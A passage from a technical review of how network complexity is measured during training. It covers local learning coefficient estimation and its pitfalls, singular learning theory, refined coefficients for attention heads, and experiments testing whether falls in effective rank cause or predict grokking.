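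5. Subtract the checkpoint's loss from the average and multiply by nβ.

These are the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used:

| | Regression transformer | Two-layer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 51,717 | 3.4 million |
| nβ | 66.7 | 21.7 |
| γ | 13.3 | 100 |
| Step size δ | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Chains and steps per chain | 10 × 5,000 | 20 × 200 |
| Computing time for one training run | Up to 72 CPU-hours | About 200 GPU-hours |

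Measuring the language model's LLC took more than 30 times as long as training it, which took about 6 GPU-hours. For the additional seeds, using fewer chains reduced the measurement to about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 hours for training.

The estimate depends on the choice of γ. Along a direction where the loss is ½hw², with curvature h, the estimate is ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). With the settings for the regression transformer, a direction with curvature 16 contributes 0.49, one with curvature 2 contributes 0.45, and one with curvature 0.02 contributes only 0.05. The true contribution is 1/2 in all three cases. The estimate is a soft count of the directions whose curvature is above about γ/(nβ), or 0.2 here. It can fall because directions with low curvature become flatter, even if the true LLC stays the same. Repeating the measurement with a few values of γ shows whether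 a trend depends on this cut-off.

### Tuning and checking the sampler

The step size should be large enough for the estimate to settle within each chain, but small enough to avoid numerical problems. Hoogland and colleagues recommend making γ as small as possible without letting the chains escape to better solutions, and β as large as possible up to 1/log n, the value theory suggests. They used a smaller β because the theoretical value requires very small steps and long chains on large datasets.

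Plotting the running estimate against the number of steps in each chain reveals three common failures:

- **The estimate explodes.** The step size or the gradient term is too large.
- **The estimate is still drifting at the end.** The step size is too small or the chain too short.
- **The estimate becomes negative.** The chain has found weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, usually because γ is too small.

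Settings that work on the final checkpoint can fail on earlier ones, so they need to be tested on several checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues reused the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. The smoothness therefore doesn't show that the sampling error is small.

The right settings vary a lot between tasks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 in different experiments. An LLC of 100 in one experiment therefore can't be compared directly with an LLC of 80 in another, and all the checkpoints in one curve should use the same settings.

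### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints aren't at one. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the estimate for a loss that is a straight slope with gradient g. The samples move downhill, and the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With the regression transformer's settings, a gradient of size 0.1 gives an estimate of −3.3, although the slope has no minimum and therefore no LLC.

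Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when γ was large enough, and they regard the reason as an open problem. In the regression transformer, the estimated learning coefficient fell by 44.1 late in training. The sampler moving to points with lower loss is unlikely to explain this fall. The test loss dropped by only about 0.08 from the start of the fall to the end of training, and if the sampler had lowered the loss by the same amount, the estimate would have dropped by about 5.

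Cai studies an alternative estimate that multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)². At an ordinary quadratic minimum, this also gives 1/2 per direction. It doesn't need the checkpoint's own loss as a baseline, but a straight slope raises it by as much as it lowers the usual estimate. Computing both is useful because a large gap between them suggests that the checkpoint isn't at a minimum.

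Noise from small batches also inflates the variance. Cai corrects for it by evaluating the same weights on several batches and subtracting the variation between batches. In five networks trained on handwritten digits, the corrected measure fell in the middle of training and then rose. The uncorrected measure kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in all five. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value, so without the correction the networks would have falsely appeared to simplify late in training.

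### How accurate the estimates are

LLC estimates can be tested on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row, because the exact LLCs of these networks are known. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million weights. Two adaptive versions of SGLD, which adjust the step for each weight as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than the others. They also ranked networks by LLC more reliably, which matters more than the exact value when tracking changes over training.

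At the step sizes where plain SGLD had an average error near zero, a significant share of its estimates diverged. When Hitchcock and Hoogland measured single attention heads in a four-layer language model, plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong estimates if the step size was too large. The RMSProp version's failures were obvious, which makes it safer when the correct value is unknown.

The errors also depend on the kind of minimum. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical minima but consistently low ones at the minima with the lowest LLC. The adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high at typical minima. If other networks behave similarly, both errors would exaggerate the fall in the LLC as a network moves from a typical minimum to a simpler one. Hoogland and colleagues used plain SGLD, so the direction of the late fall they measured is more trustworthy than its size.

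No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge for neural networks. The existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows as the weights move away from a minimum. Deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed that limit, yet the samplers still give useful estimates for them.

Shirodkar proposes a method that avoids sampling. The Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a change in its weights, falls to zero in certain directions as the weights approach a solution. The rate of this fall gives the exponent k and hence the contribution 1/(2k). The method recovered the predicted contributions in three controlled families of models, but its predictions for training runs don't apply directly to the standard Adam optimizer.

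### The regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of their regression transformer into five stages, LR1 to LR5, separated by the points where the LLC curve was briefly flat. The average loss of the sampled weights also follows from their figures. Its change is the change in the LLC estimate divided by 66.7, plus the change in the checkpoint's own loss:

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | Implied change in sampled loss |
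|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | +0.02 |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | +0.02 |

In LR1, the network learned to predict values near zero whatever the context, which is the best guess without using the examples in the list. In LR2, it learned to use those examples. The estimated LLC rose by about 170 over these two stages, nearly all of it because the checkpoint's own loss fell, while the sampled loss hardly changed. The random changes to the weights were apparently large enough to destroy most of what the network had learned.

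In LR3 and LR4, the checkpoint's loss hardly changed while the sampled loss fell, so the same kind of random changes harmed the network less. This is good evidence that something inside the network had changed. But the LLC is defined for vanishingly small increases in loss, and before LR4 the sampler raised the loss by at least 0.66 on average. The estimate therefore measures how well the network tolerates fairly large damage, which may not follow the true LLC closely.

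Several parts of the network collapsed over this period:

- **Layer normalization.** The near-zero weights in the final normalization layer, described earlier, appeared in LR3 and LR4, together with similar ones in the output layer after it. In LR4 the collapse spread to earlier layers, especially the one before the first attention block.
- **Embeddings.** From late in LR2, the matrix that encodes the inputs almost lost one of its five directions. That direction explained only 2.9% of the variance in the activations just after it, while the others explained about 24% each.
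- **Attention.** Some heads came to look at the same positions whatever the input, such as the token just before the current one.

Each of these changes could lower the LLC. If a matrix loses one direction, the weights in the next matrix that act on that direction no longer affect the loss. With 64 such weights, the LLC would fall by 32. The real network only approximates this, because the collapsed directions and weights are small rather than exactly zero, and normalization layers sit between the matrices.

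The normalization weights collapsed even though training used neither weight decay nor dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The training data had fresh noise in the y values, which can drive weights toward flatter solutions, as described earlier. But the Hessian measures rose for most of LR4, so a simple drift toward lower curvature doesn't explain the collapse well either.

The network became less accurate on unusually large inputs, those drawn with more than about three times the normal variance. This decline was clearest between steps 75,000 and 130,000, mostly before the largest fall in the LLC. But the network kept improving on lists with unusually large coefficients in the hidden rule. It had specialized in the range of inputs it saw during training, rather than becoming worse at everything unusual.

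### The language model

The language model had two layers of attention and no other hidden layers. It first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common short phrases. It then developed an induction circuit, which continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after seeing "Dursley" once, the model can complete the name when its first part appears again.

The circuit needs two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads, which look one token back, developed between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, developed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

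| Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Pairs of tokens |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No clear change found |

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may have caused the small fall in the estimated LLC just before the induction heads formed, but they leave the cause open. The loss was still falling too fast then to count as flat. The estimated LLC also fell between about steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer model, which can't form induction heads, so such a fall isn't specific to them.

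### What was replicated and what remains unproven

Hoogland and colleagues trained five models in each setting, each with different initial weights and data order. All five regression transformers went through the same five stages with very little variation. All five language models went through the first four stages, including the small fall in the LLC, but differed more late in training. The falls in the LLC are therefore repeatable in these two settings, although the detailed interpretations apply to the main runs.

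These experiments don't show that a falling LLC causes the internal changes, or that those changes account for the whole fall. Hoogland and colleagues leave causation to later work. One could test it directly by restoring the collapsed normalization weights while keeping the loss the same, then checking whether the LLC and performance on large inputs return to their earlier values.

### Why a simpler solution has more probability

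The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many weight settings give the same output. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, based on how well it fits n examples. The total probability of the region around a solution is proportional to exp(−F), where

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

F is the free energy, L is the training loss at the solution, and λ is the solution's LLC. The second term comes from volume. With n examples, the total comes mainly from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. These weights occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

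Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but one has an LLC of 10 and the other 12. With 10,000 examples, the region around the simpler solution has about 10,000², or 100 million, times as much probability, ignoring constant factors. The advantage grows with more data.

If the more complex solution fits better, the amount of data determines which solution is more probable. Suppose the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its LLC is higher by 5. The simpler solution is more probable until n reaches about 4,200, where 0.01n equals 5 log n, and the more complex one is more probable after that. Bayesian learning can therefore switch quite suddenly from the simpler solution to the more complex one as the data grow.

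### Why gradient descent need not follow

The late stages of the regression transformer don't fit this pattern well. If a simpler solution with the same loss exists, the Bayesian probability should already be concentrated there when n is large, rather than gathering around the complex solution first and moving later. Hoogland and colleagues point this out and note that existing theories of training don't account for the falls in the LLC.

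Gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning in ways that could matter here. It holds one setting of the weights at a time and has to move step by step between solutions, so it may never reach the region with the most probability. The n in the formula is the number of examples rather than the number of training steps. Gradient descent also stops at a perfect fit unless noise or weight decay keeps it moving.

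The two-weight network shows that training can also simplify a network while the LLC stays the same. Weight decay and label noise both move the weights along the curve ab = 1 toward (1, 1), although the loss and LLC are the same everywhere on the curve. The band is wider at (1, 1), so the free energy there is about 1.04 lower than at (4, 0.25), but this small difference doesn't grow with n.

Bayesian learning and SGD sometimes behave alike. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their inputs, in which both switched suddenly between ways of encoding the data. The estimated LLC changed suddenly too. This supports using the LLC to look for internal changes, but it doesn't establish that the free energy drives those changes in larger networks.

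### Measuring one component or one kind of data

The LLC of a whole network can hide opposite changes in its parts. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the estimator in two ways. To measure one attention head, they sample only that head's weights and keep the rest fixed. To measure how much the weights matter for one kind of data, they compute the loss on that kind of data instead of the training data. The two changes can be combined.

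In the same two-layer language model, the refined LLC curves for different heads started out similar and then separated. When a clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, such as looking at the previous token or continuing a repeated pattern. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more common token sequences ended with higher values than heads that carried out simple rules. This fits the idea that the LLC reflects how much information a component contains.

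Two induction heads had almost the same local learning coefficient on the full training data, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn to see which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tended to involve punctuation and program structure.

They also measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer model, so the text contained only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. On this text, the refined LLCs of some first-layer heads began to fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while those of second-layer heads rose. After step 17,000, the second-layer values began to fall too, although the LLC of the whole network was rising slightly. Some heads were apparently shifting from simple patterns to other functions. A fall in one refined LLC can therefore mean that a component has changed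 function, so it isn't enough to show that the whole network has become simpler.

Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values. The estimates also depend on the sampler. In the four-layer model that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested, the RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves for individual heads over training, but plain SGLD did not.

### Compressibility and larger models

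The LLC is also directly linked to compression. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, the weights can be stored with less precision. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a code can describe both a model and n data points while being about λ log n longer than a code based on the true distribution of the data.

A less formal argument applies this to rounding the weights. Rounding divides the space of d weights into small cells, one for each combination of rounded values. For the loss to rise by no more than ε, each cell's volume should be at most about ε^λ, which requires roughly (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. With two weights and ε = 1/256, the loss w₁² + w₂² requires 8 bits in total, while w₁²w₂⁴ requires only 2.

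Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using a preconditioned version of SGLD like the one that did well in the benchmark. At each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more distinct values to stay within that limit. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98), though the fit left out some checkpoints. Other loss tolerances gave similar results, and models with higher LLCs also tended to be harder to compress by other methods.

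This is useful support for the estimates, because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. But it is weaker than it looks, as with the correlations between RankMe and accuracy, because both quantities changed steadily over training. A stronger test would compare different models with the same loss and check whether the one with the lower LLC is also easier to compress.

The 6.9-billion-parameter model appears to be the largest with published LLC estimates, about 70 times the size of the largest network in the benchmark with known answers. In the plotted Pythia models, the estimated LLC rose during training, whereas RankMe fell in the later training of models from the same family. The Pythia models therefore concentrated their activations in fewer directions while their weights became harder to compress.

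## Dating the simplification and testing whether it causes generalization

If simplification causes generalization, it should begin before test accuracy rises, and making a network simplify earlier should make it generalize earlier. Curves of complexity and test accuracy usually can't establish causation on their own, because both change during the same stretch of training. Researchers have tested both predictions mostly using effective rank, on small arithmetic tasks. The results so far are evidence against low rank in the weights as a cause, but they don't rule out every kind of simplification.

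### Four dates for one fall

A fall in complexity has a start, a steepest point and an end, which can lie on different sides of the grokking onset. In this invented run, a researcher logs test accuracy and the effective rank of one weight matrix every 2,000 steps:

| Step | Test accuracy | Effective rank | Fall per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3% | 60 | 0.25 |
| 8,000 | 30% | 59 | 1.25 |
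| 10,000 | 96% | 55 | 3.5 |
| 12,000 | 100% | 45 | 6.25 |
| 14,000 | 100% | 30 | 5.75 |
| 16,000 | 100% | 22 | 3.0 |
| 18,000 | 100% | 18 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 16 | 0.75 |
| 22,000 | 100% | 15 | 0.25 |

The rank was also 60 at step 4,000, and it stays at 15 after step 22,000. The dates are:

- The grokking onset is step 10,000, the first at which test accuracy passes 95%.
- The steepest point is step 12,000, where the rank falls by 6.25 per 1,000 steps.
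- The start is step 8,000. Working back from the steepest point, it is the earliest step of the unbroken stretch in which the rank falls at no less than 20% of its peak rate.
- The settling time is step 18,000. By then the rank has completed 90% of its fall from 55, its value at the onset, to 15, its settled value.

The rules for the start and the steepest point come from Mehendale and Chopra. The settling rule comes from Truong, who takes the average over the last tenth of training as the settled value.

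Test accuracy sometimes crosses the threshold and drops back, which can shift these dates. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) describes a run on nested parentheses that first passed 98% at step 900 but didn't stay there for three consecutive evaluations until step 11,900. Dating the onset should therefore require several consecutive evaluations above the threshold.

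Logged curves are noisy, so they need smoothing before anyone looks for the steepest point. A centered average avoids the delay that averaging only past values adds to every date. When Mehendale and Chopra tried their centered five-point average on artificial curves, it dated a gradual fall exactly and a sudden drop 500 steps too early. They also skip the first 4,000 steps of their transformer runs, during which weight decay is still erasing the random initial weights.

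It is best to date each run separately and then average the dates. If the onsets differ by thousands of steps, averaging the curves first makes the sharp drops look like one slow decline.

### Checking that the final value has settled

If the invented run had stopped at step 16,000, the researcher would have taken 22 as the final value, and the settling rule would have given step 16,000, the last checkpoint, as the settling time. A settling time close to the end of training therefore suggests that the run was too short.

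A long plateau doesn't prove that the effective rank has settled, either. In some of Truong's networks with weak weight decay, the rank was about 22 at the onset and stayed level for a while. The weight norm then roughly doubled and the rank collapsed to about 4. Computing the settled value over the last 5%, 10% and 20% of training will reveal a collapse that is still under way, but not one that happens after the run ends.

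The settling rule gives a date even for networks that never fully generalize or never compress, so Truong's procedure excludes them before looking for trends and reports them separately. It also does not rank settings when too few remain. Truong adopted this restriction after finding that the settling time on modular addition seemed to rise with weight norm when five levels were tested (a rank correlation of 0.95), but that the correlation fell to 0.29 with nine levels.

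### How much the value at the onset can mislead

Truong applied the procedure to a small attention-free network that learned addition and multiplication modulo 59. For addition, Truong held the weight norm at nine levels, from 1.00 to 1.40 times the norm at which the network grokked when its norm was free to change. Each level had six seeds and 200,000 steps.

At every norm level where the network fully generalized, the effective rank of the embedding was much higher at the onset than at the end, typically by a factor of 3 to 5. In the networks that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. At the lowest norm, where test accuracy levelled off near 99%, it fell only from 46 to 42, while at the next level up it fell from 48 to 12. At the onset, the networks at these two levels would have looked equally complex, although one later became far simpler.

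These figures use squared singular values, while Mehendale and Chopra's use unsquared ones, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. But the overstatement also appeared with stable rank and a third measure of dimension. It was smaller in a one-layer transformer, at about 1.3 to 1.5 times the settled value, and larger on parity, where the rank fell from about 23 to 3. Truong also points to a 2022 experiment by Brown and colleagues, in which the dimension of a network's activations briefly rose at the onset and then fell below its earlier level.

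The rank settled about 17,000 to 18,000 steps after the onset, if we count it as settled once 90% of its fall is complete. Raising the threshold to 95% lengthens the delay to about 25,000 steps, and lowering it to 80% shortens it to about 11,000. In every case the delay was at least 10,000 steps.

### The effect of LayerNorm

To find out what controls the delay, Truong compared three architectures under ordinary weight decay. The measure was the share of the total fall in rank, counted from initialization, that was complete by the onset:

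| Network | Share complete at the onset |
|---|---|
| One-layer transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 |
| Network without attention | 0.66 |
| The same transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 |

Adding LayerNorm, which rescales internal signals, was the only difference between the two transformers, so it probably caused the change from 0.87 to 0.25. The exact numbers are less reliable because this comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps.

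LayerNorm might have this effect because it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. To test this, Truong set the criteria in advance, then added only a rescaling of the embedding's output. The share was 0.90, about the same as without normalization, so insensitivity to the scale of the embedding can't explain the delay. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) also found that moving LayerNorm within a transformer changes both its grokking and the compressibility of its features.

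Counting the fall in rank from initialization includes the erasure of the random initial weights, which can inflate the share that comes before the onset. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, that share was 68% counted from initialization but only 37% with the erasure left out. If adding LayerNorm also makes a network grok sooner, the initial weights have less time to decay before the onset, and that alone would lower the share counted from initialization. Comparing the two transformers' onset times would show how much this matters.

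### Rank falls as test accuracy rises

If rank falls after memorization and around the onset, the fall could be a delayed effect of either. To tell these possibilities apart, Mehendale and Chopra used 29 one-layer transformers that grokked. All had fitted their training data by step 250, but their onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000.

The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the hidden layer fell fastest an average of 905 steps after the onset of grokking, with a standard deviation of 506. When a network grokked 1,000 steps later, the steepest fall came about 1,020 steps later. If memorization had set the timing, the falls would have clustered at one step. This measure was fixed on the first 15 seeds. In another 15 trained afterward, the steepest fall came after the onset in 14 and at the onset in the other.

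From step 4,000 to the end of training, the rank fell by 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15–23% in seven networks that memorized but never generalized. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, which could explain part of the difference. The seventh had the same weight decay as the networks that grokked, and its rank fell by only 15%.

They also compared networks with the same weight decay at the same step, counting the singular directions that contain 99% of the matrix's squared norm:

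| Group | Step 5,000 | Step 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Already grokked | (none yet) | 32 |
| Would grok later | 74 | 72 |
| Never grokked | 75 | 86 |

By step 12,500, all of these networks had trained for the same number of steps with the same weight decay, so training time alone can't explain the low count in those that had grokked. At step 5,000, the network that never grokked had almost the same count as the average for the others, so the count at that step didn't predict which networks would generalize.

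In these transformers, rank and test accuracy change together, so it would be too strong to say that compression simply follows generalization. By the 20% rule, the drop in rank began about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy averaged 34%, and 37% of the drop was over by the onset. The rule counts only a fast decline as the start, so it would miss a slower one that began earlier.

The order is clearer in Mehendale and Chopra's network with one hidden layer, which generalized before its effective rank began to fall. The rank first dropped 1% below its peak about 6,400 steps after the onset of generalization, and the drop came after the onset in all 45 runs over three tasks. The late growth of the network's largest directions, which depends on the optimizer settings, caused the drop.

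### Why one delay is 900 steps and the other 17,000

One delay runs to the steepest point of the rank's fall, and the other runs until the rank settles. If the rank approaches its final value exponentially from the onset, with the remaining distance shrinking by a factor of e every 7,500 steps, it falls fastest at the onset, so the first delay is zero. But the rank takes 12,100 steps to complete 80% of its fall, 17,300 to complete 90% and 22,500 to complete 95%. These are close to Truong's delays of about 11,000, 17,500 and 25,000 steps, so a single curve could produce both a short delay to the steepest point and a long one to settling.

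The timing also depends on the network and on which matrix is measured. Using the same definition for both networks, Mehendale and Chopra found that the steepest fall came about 900 steps after the onset in their transformer and about 9,700 steps after it in their network with one hidden layer. Truong measured the embedding, which was the last matrix to simplify in that transformer. The number of embedding directions the transformer's outputs depended on had fallen halfway at about the onset and kept falling afterwards, while three other matrices reached the halfway point 700 to 1,000 steps earlier. Applying both definitions to the same matrix in the same runs would show how much of the gap remains.

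### Construct, then compress

Lei and Xu (2026) describe grokking in transformers as construction followed by compression, including a refinement phase after the network generalizes. They track this process through the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how its outputs respond to small changes. Mehendale and Chopra consider this order consistent with their own timing.

Other measures also suggest that construction comes first. According to Truong's summary, Sivasankar (2026) found that synchronization among the Fourier components of a modular addition circuit reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that features develop before the transition, and that compressibility peaks shortly after accuracy levels off, then declines slightly. Similarly, soon after grokking, the network with one hidden layer could lose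 more directions without losing accuracy than it could at the end of training.

Whether compression follows construction still depends on how compression is measured. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the weight norm was already falling while the general circuit formed, so "construct, then compress" describes the circuit and the rank better than the weight norm.

### Limiting the rank from the start

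Timing can't show causation, because a third change could drive both the rank and the test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra therefore limited the rank of one matrix throughout training. They wrote the matrix as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so its rank can't exceed r.

Writing a matrix as the product AB changes training even when r is large enough not to limit its rank. It alters the size and direction of each gradient step, and weight decay now acts on A and B separately. Shrinking the factors penalizes the sum of the singular values of AB, called the nuclear norm, which favors low rank. In the two-weight network, the smallest possible a² + b² for a given product ab is 2|ab|, so weight decay on a and b amounts to a penalty on the size of the product.

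The right comparison is therefore a factorized network without a rank limit. The network with one hidden layer shows how much this matters:

| First-layer matrix | Average onset |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12,483 |
| Factorized, no rank limit | 1,667 |
| Factorized, rank at most 64 | 2,450 |
| Factorized, rank at most 32 | 4,133 |

The network with a limit of 32 grokked three times as fast as the ordinary network, but the whole speed-up came from the factorization. The limit itself made grokking two and a half times as slow as in the factorized control, and with a limit of 16 or less the network didn't grok within 100,000 steps.

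This network normally uses most of its directions, so it isn't surprising that a limit harms it. The transformer is a fairer test, because its final solution needs only about 13 directions in the matrix feeding the hidden layer and about 8 in the embedding. The results for five runs per setting were:

| Rank limit | Hidden-layer input: runs that grokked | Average onset | Embedding: runs that grokked | Average onset |
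|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (factorized control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | |

The averages leave out runs that hadn't grokked when training ended at step 25,000, so an average from one or a few successful runs can be misleadingly early. Across the four limits, only 5 of the 20 runs with a limited embedding grokked, compared with all five controls. A limit of 16 leaves the embedding twice as many directions as the final solution needs, but none of those runs grokked, so the network apparently needs more directions to find the solution than to carry it out.

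These results rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Onsets varied by 4,000 to 6,000 steps between seeds, so five runs on each side may be too few to detect a speed-up of several thousand steps from a limit of 32 on the hidden-layer input. The embedding also did better with a limit of 24 than with 32, which is hard to explain except as chance.

Mehendale and Chopra also directly penalized the nuclear norm of the first layer in the network with one hidden layer. At a strength of 10⁻⁷, the penalty reduced the effective rank to 79 by step 11,500, compared with 116 without it, and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. At 3 × 10⁻⁸ or less, it barely changed the onset, and at 3 × 10⁻⁷ or more, the network learned nothing. Like weight decay, this penalty both shrinks the weights and lowers their rank, so either effect could have caused the delay.

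Weight decay gives further evidence that the speed of grokking doesn't depend on low rank. When the network was trained with cross-entropy, raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 moved the onset of grokking from step 10,100 to step 2,300, yet the effective rank at the end of training was higher, at 116 instead of 71.

### What these interventions leave open

A rank limit imposed from the first step constrains the network before it has found anything useful, and it leaves no room for extra directions that might help during training. Weight decay, by contrast, acts gradually and mainly removes directions that do little to reduce the loss. Pressure toward fewer dimensions could therefore help if it were applied later.

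Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, reports exactly that for activations. The method adds a penalty on the variance of hidden activations outside their d largest directions. It switches on only after 2,000 steps in networks without attention and 1,000 in transformers. These are the average grokking steps for the best setting on each task:

| Network | Task | Without penalty | With penalty | Speed-up |
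|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | Addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52 times |
| Without attention | Division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39 times |
| Without attention | Permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23 times |
| Transformer | Addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0 times |
| Transformer | Division | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8 times |
| Transformer | Permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5 times |

For models without attention trained on addition, turning the penalty on between steps 2,000 and 4,000 worked best. Turning it on at step 500 or 1,000 made grokking slower and less consistent, which supports the idea that early constraints hinder learning.

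It's less clear that lower dimension caused the speed-up. On addition, the best average came from a target of 64 dimensions, half the width of the layer, while targets of 8 or fewer were slower. If reducing dimension helped, tighter targets should help more, at least until they left too little room for the solution. The comparison networks had no penalty, so the effect of fewer dimensions can't be separated from the effect of adding any penalty on the activations. A penalty of similar size on the activations' total variance would be a better control, for the same reason that Mehendale and Chopra needed a factorized one.

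Kazanskii also found that the dimension of the activations always collapsed before grokking, which seems to contradict the timing results for weights. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Kazanskii counted a network as having grokked once its test accuracy had stayed above 99.9% of its training accuracy for 100 steps, which happens later than reaching a 95% threshold, and counted the dimension as having collapsed once it had fallen to half its initial value in the deepest layer. Without the penalty, the collapse happened at about steps 15,000 to 25,000, hundreds of thousands of steps before most of the networks grokked.

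With the learning rate and weight decay in these runs, the initial weights shrink by a factor of e every 10,000 steps. The early collapse may therefore partly reflect the random initial weights decaying away. Applying the same measure to networks that memorize and never generalize would test this. Whatever its cause, the collapse happens so long before grokking that it can't be enough to produce generalization.

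The size of a speed-up also depends on the baseline. The blog post *a simple method for accelerating grokking*, which adds a penalty on the weight norm once training accuracy reaches 99%, points out that another method's reported 50-fold speed-up was measured against a baseline without weight decay. That baseline took about 40,000 steps, while the post's own baseline with weight decay took about 2,000. Kazanskii's baselines do use weight decay, but the networks without attention were so slow that they could speed up much more than the transformers could.

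Making generalization start sooner doesn't by itself show what causes it, because quite different interventions can have that effect. *The Geometric Origin of Grokking* proposes to speed up generalization with a loss that pushes the representations of different tokens apart, whereas Kazanskii's penalty concentrates activations in fewer directions. The two effects can coexist, since points can be far apart in a space of few dimensions, but the two methods suggest that many changes to training can shorten the delay.

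Two experiments would test causation more directly. The first would take a single checkpoint after memorization and shrink its weights by the same amount in two ways, either only along the small directions or evenly along all of them. If lower rank helps, shrinking only the small directions should make generalization start earlier than shrinking all of them evenly. The second experiment would stop the rank from falling during the transition and check whether test accuracy still rises. The network with one hidden layer already comes close to this second test. With a weight decay of 0.1, it generalized fully although its effective rank barely fell, so generalization does not require the rank of the weights to fall, at least in that network.

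### Early-warning signals

Even if simplification doesn't cause generalization, some internal change might predict it. To be useful, such a signal must appear early enough to act on and must not appear in runs that never generalize. Many proposed signals appear early enough, but fewer have passed a test for false alarms.

One candidate is Fourier concentration, which measures how close each hidden unit's weights are to a single wave. It comes from the Fourier transform of a unit's weights, scaled so that the squared components add up to 1. The sum of their fourth powers is 0.5 for a single frequency and about 0.02 to 0.03 for random weights. Mehendale and Chopra raised an alarm when a measure rose three standard deviations above its average in an initial baseline window. These are their results for two lengths of window:

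| Signal | Baseline window | Runs with an alarm before the onset | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier concentration, transformer | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7,625 | 7 of 7 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 5,250 | 7 of 7 |
| Fourier concentration, one hidden layer | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 10,000 | 5 of 5 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 7,500 | 5 of 5 |
| Gradient norm, one hidden layer | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 9,000 | 5 of 5 |
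| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 2,500 | 0 of 5 |

Fourier concentration rose in every run, including all 12 that never generalized. The alarm went off in all 21 transformers, but only 14 grokked, so it did not help predict which ones would. In the network with one hidden layer, the lead time was also an artifact of the baseline window. Fourier concentration rises steadily there, so the alarm goes off as soon as the window ends, and a shorter window gives a longer lead.

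The gradient norm did better with a window of 5,000 steps. But this was the only one of 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold that caught every run early without a false alarm, and Mehendale and Chopra treat it as exploratory. Its alarm came at about step 10,000, when test accuracy already averaged 37%, so anyone with labelled test data would have seen the change coming without it.

Information-theoretic measures of the weights haven't signaled the onset any earlier. One such measure is effective rank, which is computed from an entropy. In the network with one hidden layer, it changed before the onset in at most 2 of 15 runs, and typically changed thousands of steps later.

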